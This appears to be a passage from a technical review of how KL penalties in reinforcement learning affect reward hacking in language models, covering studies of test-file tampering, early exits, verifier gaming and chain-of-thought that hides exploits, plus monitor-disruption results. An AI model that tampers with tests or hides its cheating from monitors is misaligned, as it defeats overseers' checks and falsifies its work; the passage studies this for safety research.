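Memorisation is another candidate explanation. The same three exploits work on every problem, so the model can memorise one instead of working it out each time. The researchers reject this because Olmo 32B hacked with faithful reasoning in the runs without the penalty. That result shows that memorisation isn't sufficient, but it could still be necessary. Their table implies that if each problem needed a different exploit, the model might have to plan in writing, and the reward would then reinforce the plan despite the penalty.

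The model may also work out the exploit in its internal computation, without writing the steps down or relying on memorisation. The researchers admit that they can hardly distinguish this hidden reasoning from memorisation. They think hidden reasoning is less likely because they would expect a model that reasons about cheating to become more misaligned in other ways, and the unfaithful models did not show much of that.

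They prefer the explanation that the penalty keeps the model from writing about the exploit. The best evidence for this is what happened when they removed the penalty from the reasoning alone.

### Changing which tokens the penalty covers

In that experiment, the KL penalty applied only to the final code and left the reasoning free. Unfaithful reasoning fell to about half its previous rate. (One sentence in the post says that the penalty was on the reasoning, but this must be a slip, since the heading, the description of the set-up and the figure's caption all say it was on the output.)

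So the penalty on reasoning tokens seems to cause much of the effect, but not all of it. The rest could be habit or could come from the penalty on the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training pressure on outputs alone can change the reasoning. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise to making its reasoning look safe too. Because the output depends on the reasoning, training can also reinforce safe-looking reasoning for leading to safe-looking outputs. The first mechanism fits an output-only KL penalty better, since a penalty in the loss passes no credit back to the reasoning.

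The team also tried keeping the full KL penalty and subtracting 0.5 points from any response with unfaithful reasoning. The reasoning became almost completely faithful. The deduction was small next to the 4 points for passing the tests, but group normalisation can make it decisive. If all 16 answers in a group pass and half are unfaithful, the half point is the only difference between their rewards. The faithful answers then get an advantage of +1 and the unfaithful ones −1, the same as if half the group had failed the tests.

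The same language-model judge both assigned the deduction and measured the improvement, so this result doesn't show whether the model learned to describe its exploits honestly or learned what satisfies that judge. The researchers raise this worry and are unsure whether anyone should train directly for faithfulness. A second judge, or human readers, could check whether the improvement holds. The model also still exploited the tests, so the deduction makes cheating easier to see but no less common.

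### Do models that admit to hacking become worse?

One result from the June study weakens the case for dropping the penalty. Olmo models that hacked with faithful reasoning scored about three times as high on the misalignment tests as those that hacked with unfaithful reasoning. This held both for the model trained without a penalty and for the one trained with a penalty plus the faithfulness deduction. Since the second model still had the KL penalty, the difference seems tied to whether the reasoning was faithful, not to the penalty itself.

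The researchers suggest that a model which repeatedly writes out its decision to cheat comes to treat cheating as part of its character, while one that cheats without spelling out the decision learns only that specific behaviour. If so, developers face a trade-off between having reasoning they can monitor and keeping the cheating from spreading to other behaviour.

A more mundane explanation is that some misalignment tests look for bad intentions in what the model writes, so a model that has learned not to write down its intentions will score better even if its behavior hasn't improved. Golechha and colleagues list this as a limitation.

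The March figures are also less consistent than a threefold difference suggests. Each score averages several tests of misaligned behaviour. Olmo 7B scored 4.0% with no penalty and 4.3% with a penalty weight of 0.02. For Olmo 32B, the two highest scores in the sweep over hints and weights came from runs without a penalty (8.6% and 4.9%), but the third-highest, 4.4%, came from the heaviest weight, 0.1. These scores come mostly from two tests, in which the model can disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague. The document-trained Olmo 7B framed the colleague in 65% of cases in one run and 39% in another that differed only in its random seed. Training on the documents also raised the scores of two models before RL started.

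A separate study, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026), found faithful reasoning and almost no misalignment. The researchers trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a more varied set of hackable coding tasks, with no KL penalty and no advance description of the exploits. GPT-OSS typically thought about the problem, wrote something like "but we can cheat", and then considered at length how to do it. Its scores on tests of broader misalignment stayed around 1% or lower. The researchers list the missing penalty among the possible reasons their results differ from earlier work. But if AISI's pattern held generally, leaving out the penalty should have produced more misalignment, not less.

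Kimi K2.5 also learned to hack in these runs, mostly by writing the expected outputs directly into its code, but the researchers never saw an explicit statement in its reasoning that it was going to cheat. This suggests that leaving out the penalty doesn't guarantee statements as clear as those in GPT-OSS's reasoning. It doesn't prove that Kimi's reasoning was unfaithful, because a model can describe hard-coding an answer without calling it cheating.

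### Whether this happens in ordinary training

The exploits in the AISI studies are realistic, since MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same ones in Anthropic's production environments. But the set-up was unusually favourable to hidden exploits, because the prompt described them, the problems were almost impossible for the models to solve honestly, and three short tricks worked on every problem. In ordinary training, models get a wider range of tasks and can solve many of them honestly, and some exploits take enough planning that the model may have to write the plan down.

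The researchers say that most openly described frontier recipes, including DeepSeek's and Kimi's, use a reverse-KL-style penalty. But several large open recipes since March 2025 have none, and DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a penalty weight of 0.001, a twentieth of the 0.02 used in the main AISI comparisons. The smallest non-zero weight in the March sweep was 0.005, so these experiments don't show whether a penalty as light as R1-Zero's would hide exploits.

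Some companies may want to assure outsiders that they put no training pressure on their models' reasoning, so that monitors can rely on it. UK AISI argues that these companies should also disclose any KL penalty, because the penalty acts on the reasoning even when no reward does. This recommendation doesn't depend on how common the penalty is. UK AISI adds that length penalties, terms that control randomness, and training a model to imitate another model's token probabilities may exert similar pressure, though it has not tested these.

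## Whether exploits are already likely before reinforcement learning

A KL penalty does little to discourage exploits that the reference model already produces often. Under the standard reverse KL, raising an exploit from 15% of the responses to a prompt to 50% adds a penalty of only about 0.3β, compared with 6.2β if the exploit starts at one in a million. The effect of dropping the penalty therefore depends partly on how likely exploits are before RL begins.

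Some researchers find that RL only selects among errors the model was already making. Others find that it turns behaviour that was rare or unobserved at the start into the model's main strategy, which they call learned exploitation. Much of this disagreement may be because they have mostly studied different kinds of error.

### Mistakes that were there from the start

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models on programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. The problems came from MBPP, a public collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 more tests per task. Zhang rewarded programs for passing the original tests in half of the runs and the extra tests in the other half, keeping everything else the same. Zhang preregistered the main analysis and trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion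 parameters with GRPO for 400 steps, using five random seeds and a KL penalty weight β of 0.

A false positive here is a program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones. In the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. The share also stayed flat in Llama 3.2 1B and fell slightly in DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B. On held-out problems, the Qwen model trained with the stronger tests finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points.

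The starting models already made these mistakes. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from each model and recorded what fraction of the passing ones were false positives. That fraction predicted where false positives would earn reward during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 for Qwen. Zhang also found that on 9 of 11 problems where a particular wrong output kept earning reward, that output was at least as common among the starting models' false positives as among the trained models'.

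Training could have increased the share of false positives, because in about 12% of the Qwen groups where any program passed, every passing program was a false positive, and GRPO reinforced only those. The share did not grow, however. Zhang searched for signs of deliberate cheating and found none. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model does not appear to have settled on a trick. Close inspection confirmed real bugs in about 48% of Qwen's false positives. The others failed the extra tests for reasons such as faulty tests or time limits.

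The share stayed at 15% without a KL penalty (β = 0), so there was no increase in these errors for a penalty to prevent.

But the runs were small. Zhang's 2,821 false positives were 8.82% of Qwen's responses in the weak-test runs, which implies about 32,000 responses, or 6,400 per run. With eight responses per prompt, each run visited each of the 250 training problems about three times. A wrong program that works on only one problem had little chance to become the model's usual answer to that problem in three visits. An exploit that the model writes once in a million responses would probably never have appeared.

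Zhang also ran the Llama and DeepSeek models for 800 steps and again found no growth, although the Llama runs had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points. This is good evidence that common mistakes do not quickly become more frequent in small models, but it does not show what happens to rare exploits.

### Errors that work once and errors that work everywhere

The one-line `is_prime` lookup passes the tests for `is_prime` and almost no others. If the model writes it for another problem, the line fails and training makes it less likely. But calling `sys.exit(0)` may pass the tests for every problem, in which case each use makes the model more likely to do it on all of them.

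Li and colleagues measured this effect in their 101,706-parameter multiplication transformer. The model answers 64 problems, each with 100 possible two-digit answers, so they could compute the exact probability of every answer at every step. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer while keeping the verifier's error rate fixed. The main runs had no KL penalty.

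They had planted the wrong answers in the model's earlier training, so it did hack before RL. On average, 12.8% of the probability on accepted answers was on wrong ones. After RL, the average over ten seeds was:

| Problems that accept the same wrong answer | Before RL | After RL | After RL, learning rate three times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 64 | 12.8% | 2.5% | about 3% |
| 64 of 64 | 12.8% | 16.0% | about 73% |

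The 16.0% average depends heavily on one run. The ten runs ended between 2% and 56%, and without the highest the average would be about 11%, below the starting level. At the higher learning rate, the shared error grew in all ten runs. It also grew by 66 points under ordinary sampled GRPO, while the error accepted on one problem fell by 10 points.

A simplified version of their derivation shows why sharing matters. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer h the same probability p on each of N problems, and passes the verifier at the same rate V on all of them. The advantage of h, without dividing by the standard deviation, is its reward minus the average reward:

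- On a problem that accepts h, the advantage is 1 − V. The model writes h with probability p, so the average push is p · (1 − V) upwards.
- On a problem that rejects h, the advantage is −V, and the average push is p · V downwards.

The same parameters produce the answers to every problem, so a push on one problem also moves h on the others. If it moves h equally everywhere, and a fraction u of the problems accept h, the pushes add up to

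N · p · ( u − V )

At a pass rate of 50%, an error accepted on one problem in 64 has u − V = −0.48 and becomes less common, while one accepted on every problem has u − V = +0.5 and becomes more common. As the pass rate rises, an error must be accepted on a larger fraction of problems to keep spreading. An error accepted on three-quarters of the problems could therefore spread early in training and decline later.

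In practice, the model writes h more often on some problems than on others. If it writes h mainly on problems that accept it, few rejections push h down. The relevant fraction is therefore weighted by how often the model writes h on each problem and how strongly an update on one problem affects another. To test this, Li and colleagues started every condition from the same model, which wrote the shared error about equally often on all 64 problems, and changed only which problems accepted it. The error became less frequent whenever any of the problems rejected it.

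Under the filter result, training with a KL penalty leaves the proportions among equally rewarded responses unchanged. The result does not hold here because it describes an optimum at which the probabilities for each prompt can be set independently. Prompts share parameters, so a gradient update on one prompt also changes the probabilities for others, and when β is 0 there is no penalty to push the proportions back toward their original values.

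To check that sharing the transformer across problems was responsible, the researchers gave each problem its own copy. The number of problems on which the error was accepted then made almost no difference. Even an error accepted on all 64 problems fell by 9 points.

The formula is only a rough guide. A more detailed version correctly predicted the direction of the effect from other problems in 70% of the individual cases checked. The direction also depends on the learning rate. At ten times the original rate, even the error accepted on only one problem grew by 21 points, though accuracy also collapsed. A shared error here is the same two-digit string across problems. In a language model, the habit of writing lookup tables may work on many problems, even though the text of each table suits only one.

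### Exploits that grew from almost nothing

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploit that works on every puzzle. Each puzzle describes some trains and identifies the ones that travel east. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the pattern, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A weak verifier checks only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. A stricter verifier renames the trains and cars before checking, so a list of names fails but a real rule still passes.

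They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, a 7-billion-parameter model, for about 500 steps, one with each verifier. Under the weak verifier, the rewards from the two checks rose together until about step 250, then separated. By the end, the weak check gave about 3.5 points more, out of a maximum of 10. Under the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

Helff and colleagues do not state β, but they say they followed the default Olmo 3 set-up, and *Olmo 3* removes the KL loss, so β was almost certainly 0. The two checks agreed at first, so the starting model had no visible tendency to list names. When they tested the released 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 1,000 puzzles, it never took the shortcut, but it also solved very few of the harder ones.

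Longer training may lead models to take the shortcut. The released 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took it on none of the 1,000 puzzles, while Olmo 3.1, which had more RL, took it on 13. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini took it on 84 when set to reason at length and on none at its lowest reasoning setting. These released models differ in too many ways to show what caused the shortcuts. The two training runs are better evidence, though each verifier was used in only one run.

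The exploit was rare at the start and grew rapidly after a delay in a run with no KL penalty, as someone worried about dropping the penalty would expect. This doesn't show that a penalty would have stopped it. Olmo 3 does not divide rewards by their standard deviation, so if a correct answer earns 10 points, a penalty weight of 0.1 has the same effect as a weight of 0.01 with a reward of 1. On puzzles the model could not solve, the penalty would need a weight of about 0.72 to keep an exploit below half of the responses, even if the exploit started at one in a million. The reward from the strict check levelled off instead of collapsing, which suggests that the exploit mostly replaced failed responses.

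*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) showed the loss of honest solutions more clearly. The model must use given numbers to write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target. It writes its answer in one file but can also edit the file that tests it, so it can pass by changing the target or making the test always succeed. The researchers know whether each answer really solves the problem, but do not use this information in training.

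They applied GRPO to eight openly available models. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the arithmetic.

The researchers then took models that had not hacked and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. This kind of fine-tuning is a common way to prepare a model for RL. When o4-mini couldn't find an answer, it had sometimes cheated, and because the researchers kept every solution that passed the tests, about 1.2% of the examples (fewer than 200) were hacks. After the fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. Within 100 steps of RL, several had learned to exploit the tests, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually did so in 96% of its responses. Llama 3.1 8B received the same fine-tuning, but its hacking rate stayed near zero.

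To test the proportion of hacks separately from the amount of data, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. With 5%, hacking spread more slowly in all three models. Llama 3.2 3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% at every proportion, while Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with 5% hacks and at 45–52% with 10% or 20%. A higher starting probability therefore made hacking spread faster, but changed the final rate in only some models.

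The main description of this training does not give a KL penalty weight, so the experiment cannot show what happens without a penalty. The fine-tuning also changes what a penalty could do. The reference model is usually the fine-tuned model, and in that case the penalty keeps the policy close to a model that already produces the exploit. If the exploit starts at 1% of responses on a problem the model cannot solve, the optimal policy uses it in most responses when the penalty weight is below about 0.22.

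The penalty should work better on problems the model can solve. Some of these models switched from correct solutions to hacks during training. By the filter result, this can't happen at a penalised optimum, because honest solutions were much more likely than hacks at the start. Khalifa and colleagues' result therefore looks like a case where a substantial penalty could help, even though contamination had made the exploit more likely.

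Moya and colleagues give a more extreme example. They fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B to produce correct answers and hacks equally often on a digit-replacement task whose verifier checked only the last two digits. The prompt contained a wrong answer with the correct last two digits, so copying it always passed. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the model passed the verifier on 99.4% of test prompts but answered only 2.2% correctly. The main description of the run gives no penalty weight either, but the optimal policy under a KL penalty would have kept roughly half of the accepted answers correct.

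A KL penalty can therefore still help when an exploit is already common. It cannot make the exploit rare, but it can stop the exploit from displacing honest solutions that are just as common. In a simpler model without a penalty, Moya and colleagues found that the initial share of hacks among accepted responses determined whether correctness rose or fell. When hacks began at 10%, correctness rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

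### Honest mistakes and deliberate bypasses

The main results compare as follows:

| Study | Model size | β | Hacking before RL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 1–1.5 billion | 0 | Yes, about 15% of passing programs for Qwen | No growth |
| Li and colleagues, error accepted on one problem | 101,706 | 0 | Yes, 12.8% of accepted answers, planted | Fell to 2.5% |
| Li and colleagues, error accepted on all problems | 101,706 | 0 | Yes, 12.8%, planted | 16.0% on average, about 73% at a higher learning rate |
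| Helff and colleagues | 7 billion | Not stated, almost certainly 0 | None visible | Grew from about step 250 |
| Khalifa and colleagues, after contaminated fine-tuning | 3–8 billion | Not given in the main description | Almost none | Up to 96% of responses |
| Moya and colleagues | 0.5 billion | Not given in the main description | Yes, about half of accepted answers, planted | Almost all accepted answers wrong |

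Honest mistakes that pass weak tests are likely because models make many mistakes while trying to solve a problem, and a suite of three tests misses some of them. To bypass the tests, a model has to stop working on the problem and tamper with the checker instead, for example by rewriting the test file. Few programmers do this in public code, so a model that imitates such code should rarely do it either. Fine-tuning on another model's hacks makes it more likely, and so does describing the exploit in the prompt, as in the AISI experiments.

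The hacks that Khalifa and colleagues saw fit this. The model trained on o4-mini's hacks almost always rewrote the test. The Qwen2.5-3B model, which learned to hack through RL alone, instead changed the target number to match the result of its own expression. That is closer to a legitimate attempt than rewriting the test, and was probably more likely before RL.

Mistakes also work on fewer problems than bypasses do. Each of Zhang's false positives worked on one problem, while editing a test file works on all of them. Li and colleagues suggest this may explain why Zhang found no growth and Khalifa and colleagues found a lot, but nobody has measured its effect in those experiments. Errors also had far fewer chances to spread in Zhang's runs, where a given wrong program could be rewarded on only one problem, which training visited about three times. Khalifa and colleagues trained for five passes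 over thousands of problems, and the same bypass could be rewarded on every one.

In these studies, the errors that were common at the start were mostly specific to one problem, while the bypasses that were rare at the start worked everywhere. The difference in outcomes could therefore come from either how common an error was or how widely it worked. Li and colleagues varied only how widely an error works, and that alone reversed the result. No study here varies a bypass's prior probability over a wide range, such as from one in a hundred to one in a million, while keeping how widely it works the same.

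An exploit's probability can also change during training, long before the exploit becomes frequent. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found that honest solutions dominated early in their runs. Programs that passed the tests but only part of a stricter check then became more common, followed by open hacking, which eventually reached a rate of about 65%. Reasoning about how to exploit the tests appeared roughly 60 steps before hacking became frequent. A model might therefore reach a rare exploit through intermediate behaviours that are closer to honest work, with each step fairly likely given the last.

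### Measuring the starting probability

Exploits can be measured directly before RL by running the starting model on the training prompts, with the same tools and file access it will have in RL, and counting exploits using hidden tests or human checks. The training verifier alone cannot provide this count because, as Moya and colleagues prove, its records are the same whether an answer it accepts is right or wrong.

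Ruling out rare exploits by counting them requires many samples. If n responses contain no exploit, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. Zhang's 16 samples per problem can miss an error that occurs 17% of the time on that problem (the exact limit for n = 16), and the results from the 1,000 puzzles in Helff and colleagues' test are consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million responses, more than half as many as R1-Zero generated in its entire training run.

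After training, researchers can work backwards from the exploits the model has learned. If π is the trained model and π₀ the starting model, the starting probability of an exploit on a given prompt is

P₀(exploit) = average, over responses y from π, of [ 1 if y uses the exploit, otherwise 0 ] · π₀(y) / π(y)

If half of the trained model's responses use the exploit, and the starting model was on average 500,000 times less likely to write those responses, then the exploit's probability before training was one in a million. Code that computes a KL penalty already computes both models' probabilities for each response. The estimate can be very noisy for long responses, because a few of them dominate the average, and it will be too low if the starting model had ways of using the exploit that the trained model has abandoned. But it could distinguish an exploit that began at one in a thousand from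 one that began at one in a billion, at least for short programs.

Researchers would also need to know how many problems each exploit works on, and how often the model tries it where it fails. Li and colleagues showed that the effect of verifier errors depends on more than their number. Their verifier initially accepted one wrong answer on all 64 problems, plus a different wrong answer on each. Either removing the shared answer or removing the separate ones eliminated 64 errors, but the trained model was 98.7% accurate in the first case and 90.9% in the second. The gap grew to 38 points at a higher learning rate.

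Even an accurate measurement of how likely an exploit is before RL would not predict when it takes over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems in 325 runs, and recorded the first step at which at least half of the responses were hacks. Models that hacked more before RL sometimes took longer to reach that point. Models reached it sooner with larger groups of responses per prompt, and when easy problems came before hard ones. The runs varied in model size, problem order, group size and learning rate, but not in KL penalty weight.

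A more decisive experiment would use exploits that work on every problem but differ in their measured starting probability, and train on each with several values of β. That would test whether the penalty matters most for rare exploits, without the number of problems each exploit works on confounding the result.

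## Comparing training with a penalty, without one, and with other anchors

Few researchers have trained the same language model with a KL penalty, without one, and with some other restraint. Ackermann and colleagues did this on grade-school mathematics, using either a program or another language model to grade the answers. When a language model graded them, the penalty kept one of the trained models from a near-total collapse. When a program did, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy and barely changed the larger one's.

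### A judge that stray brackets can fool

The problems came from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school word problems. The models were Qwen2.5-Instruct with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation. There was only one update per batch, so the clip had no effect.

In the first setting, a program awarded up to 2 points for correctness. In the other, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct acted as the judge. It saw the problem, the correct answer and the model's whole response, and gave a correctness score from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 2 points. In both settings the model could also earn points for formatting. Accuracy on held-out problems came out as follows:

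| Reward and model size | Before training | No restraint | KL penalty, β = 0.05 | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a restraint, the smaller model's judge score rose sharply while its real accuracy peaked early. Ackermann and colleagues saw it write excessive brackets and new HTML tags, which the judge rewarded even though it had the correct answer to compare against. The larger model's accuracy ended at 1.9%, far below where it started. Some of that fall may be because the test program couldn't find the answer among stray tags, so the figure may overstate how much arithmetic ability the model lost.

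The evidence for the penalty comes almost entirely from the larger model. The smaller model's judge results are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of 3.8 points without the penalty and 1.7 with it. The 3.5-point difference could therefore easily be noise. The larger model's results have no error bars and appear to be single runs. The 54-point gap is hard to dismiss, but whether a run collapses can depend on the seed.

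Even there, the penalty only limited the loss of accuracy. The penalised 1.5-billion model was 17 points less accurate when trained with the judge than with the program, and the model with gradient regularisation was 8 points less accurate. In training with the program, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points. This fits the argument that a penalty is unnecessary when a reliable program checks short answers.

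The comparison also favours gradient regularisation somewhat. For both methods, the researchers reused conservative strengths from their experiments with learned rewards instead of tuning them for these problems. But they tried two learning rates with gradient regularisation and the higher one worked better, while the runs with the penalty used the lower one. A better-tuned penalty might close part of the gap.

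On MATH, a harder set of problems with a rule-based reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 54.8% without a restraint and to 57.6% with gradient regularisation. No run used a KL penalty. Between steps 250 and 1,000, the unrestrained model lost accuracy in four of five difficulty groups and gained only in the easiest. Ackermann and colleagues call this reward hacking because the model concentrates on easy reward. They use the term loosely, since they do not report the checker accepting any wrong answers.

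### How gradient regularisation works

Gradient regularisation is not an anchor in the strict sense, because it never compares the model with its starting version. It favours parameter settings at which a slight change in the parameters would change the reward only slightly. One update works like this:

1. The model writes answers, the reward function scores them, and the training code computes the gradient g of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
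2. The code moves the parameters a small distance along g, by ε · g, which makes the model slightly worse. It leaves the input and output layers alone.
3. It computes the gradient again at this new point, using the same answers. Call the result g′.
4. It restores the original parameters and updates them using g + γ · (g′ − g)/ε.

The term (g′ − g)/ε estimates how the gradient changes along its own direction. Adding it to the update penalises the squared length of the gradient, with strength γ. In the mathematics runs, γ and ε were both 0.001, so apart from clipping, the update reduced to g′, the gradient measured at the slightly worse point.

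Computing the second gradient added little to the training time. In the MATH runs, it lengthened an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. On GSM8K, a run with gradient regularisation and the 1.5-billion-parameter judge reached about the same accuracy, in about the same time, as a run with a 4-billion-parameter judge and no gradient regularisation.

The argument that this should reduce hacking starts with how a reward can be wrong. Suppose the judge scores a wrong answer 1, but scores the same answer 5 when it includes stray tags. The two answers mean the same thing, so at least one score is badly mistaken. A model that relies on the tags is also at a sharp maximum, where a small change to its parameters could greatly reduce its reward.

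Ackermann and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the reward's error, measured by how badly it predicts preferences between pairs of answers:

excess error ≥ 2 · ( σ(K) − σ(Lδ) )² · P

Here P is the probability that two sampled answers lie within a distance δ of each other but differ in reward by more than K. L is an upper limit on how fast true quality can change with distance, σ is the logistic function, and K must be larger than Lδ. The more often the model produces similar answers with very different rewards, the larger the error must be. In the judge runs, the gradient norm did increase as hacking began.

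The researchers admit several gaps in their theory. Their proof that flat maxima avoid such pairs assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas a language model chooses discrete tokens. It also requires a measure of distance between answers, which is hard to define for text. The bound assumes that true quality changes gradually, but changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Finally, the theory covers only sharp maxima. If a reward is wrong across a flat region, the method could encourage hacking there and the length of the gradient would not reveal it, though the researchers saw no case of this.

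Test suites might allow a hack that gradient regularisation can't penalise. A program that exits before the tests run passes on every problem, whatever else it contains, so its reward would stay the same under many small changes. And when every answer in a group passes, honest or not, all the advantages are zero and so is the gradient. Gradient regularisation would then have nothing to penalise. This is an inference, because the experiments covered mathematics, summaries and general instructions, but no code.

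### Why a reset is not the same as a smaller β

Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which replace the reference model with the current model at intervals, as in DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero. They usually reset every 200 steps, whereas ProRL resets when the reward stops rising. Ackermann and colleagues found it important to train past that point, because the gradient shrinks much more after it.

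In theory, as with R1-Zero, resetting the reference model between k stretches of training, each reaching its optimum at KL penalty weight β, gives the same result as a single run at β/k. An experiment tested this by comparing a run at β = 0.3 with resets to one at β = 0.06 without them. By step 1,200, the run with resets had completed six stretches, so the two should have been close to the same optimum.

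The task was to summarise Reddit posts, with a small reward model for training and a larger one standing in for human judgement. The two runs reached similar scores from the small model, but the larger one scored the run with resets clearly higher, and no run with a constant β and no resets matched it. Keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/i in the i-th stretch helped, but not enough to match the run with resets.

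The equivalence concerns where training would end, and the difference seems to come from how training gets there. After each reset, the gradient first spiked and the reward rose quickly. Later the gradient shrank, and so did the reward model's errors on the current model's summaries. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that training between resets settles in a flat region where the reward model is more accurate, and that the new reference then keeps the model near that region. A weaker penalty towards the original model doesn't keep it there.

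The gains were large for three of four models. With a constant reference, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time, and with resets 78.1%. The exception was Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 82.5% and 82.0%. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets had no consistent advantage over an ordinary penalty:

| Restraint on AlpacaFarm | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
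|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

These are win rates against reference answers, judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. When the researchers repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with different reward models, gradient regularisation had the largest advantage with the weaker ones. Resets did slightly better with the most accurate reward model, where there was less hacking to prevent.

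All the evidence for resets comes from learned rewards. With a pass-or-fail verifier, resets carry a particular risk because they copy any exploit the model has picked up into the reference model. Raising an exploit from one in a million responses to 90% produces a reverse-KL penalty of about 12β. If a reset happens when the exploit is at 30%, raising it to 90% adds only about 0.8β, and the penalty now discourages the model from giving up the exploit.

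### Comparing where policies end up

A KL penalty compares the actions two policies take in the same state. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes comparing which states the policies reach. It uses each policy's occupancy, the share of time the policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less.

One of their simulators shows why the difference can matter. A policy gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient, and its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. If the policy gives slightly less insulin at each step, its actions stay close to the original policy's, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range, which a penalty on occupancy would detect.

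Without a penalty, training lowered the true reward in this simulator from −72.6 to −599 (in thousands). A KL penalty on actions prevented the collapse, but even at its best weight it reached only −73.4, no better than the starting policy. The best occupancy penalty reached −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training directly on the true reward. Occupancy penalties also did better than action penalties in simulators of traffic, where an action penalty already worked well, and pandemic policy, and in a gridworld, a small grid of squares that an agent moves around. None of these four experiments used a language model.

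Laidlaw and colleagues support their method with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the training reward and the true reward in the situations the starting policy visits. With both gains measured in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( training-reward gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

The last term uses the χ² divergence, which averages the ratio of the two policies' occupancies and subtracts one. If the right-hand side is positive, the policy has really improved. The paper also proves that penalties on action probabilities can give almost no such guarantee in general.

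A language model that answers one prompt with one response has no later states to drift into, so the two kinds of comparison are equivalent. The language-model experiment therefore compares only χ² with KL. With a larger reward model as the true reward, the starting model scored 16.37, and unrestrained training lowered the score to 9.16. Both penalties prevented this collapse. At their best weights, χ² reached 16.94 and KL reached 16.81, a small difference given that the KL results varied by 0.27 between seeds.

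For rare exploits the difference could be larger, because χ² grows with the probability ratio itself and KL only with its logarithm. Suppose only one kind of response to a prompt passes, its prior probability is p, and a penalty of λ · √χ² is subtracted from a reward of 0 or 1. That response takes over only if λ is below √( p(1 − p) ), which is about 0.001 for a one-in-a-million exploit and 0.1 for an honest solution that starts at one in 100. Any weight between those values lets the honest solution take over on its prompt but prevents the exploit from doing so on its own. Under reverse KL, the corresponding halfway weights, at which the passing response reaches a probability of one half, are 0.072 and 0.22. They differ by a factor of about 3, compared with about 100 for the χ² penalty.

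This calculation treats each response as a single unit and each prompt separately, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not test it on a pass-or-fail verifier. A χ² penalty also would not help to choose between an honest solution and an exploit that earn the same reward on the same prompt, because at its optimum, as at KL's, responses with equal rewards keep their original proportions.

### When no penalty weight works

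A penalty can also fail at every weight. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested for this in four gridworlds, each with a flaw in its reward. They trained three policies for each. The frozen policy learned in a safe version of the gridworld and then stopped, the hacking policy learned from the flawed reward, and the intended policy learned from the true reward. Then they scored each policy by

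F = J − λ · D

where J is the flawed reward it earns and D is the divergence of its occupancy from the frozen policy's. A useful penalty weight λ has to rank the intended policy above both of the others, which requires two conditions:

- To beat the frozen policy, whose divergence is zero: λ < (J_intended − J_frozen) / D_intended
- To beat the hacking policy: λ · (D_hacking − D_intended) > J_hacking − J_intended

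Suppose the frozen policy earns a reward of 1, the intended policy earns 3 at a KL divergence of 2 from the frozen policy, and the hacking policy earns 10 at a divergence of 4. With the penalty subtracted, the intended policy scores higher than the frozen one only if the penalty's weight is below 1, and higher than the hacking one only if the weight is above 3.5. No single weight can therefore make the intended policy score highest.

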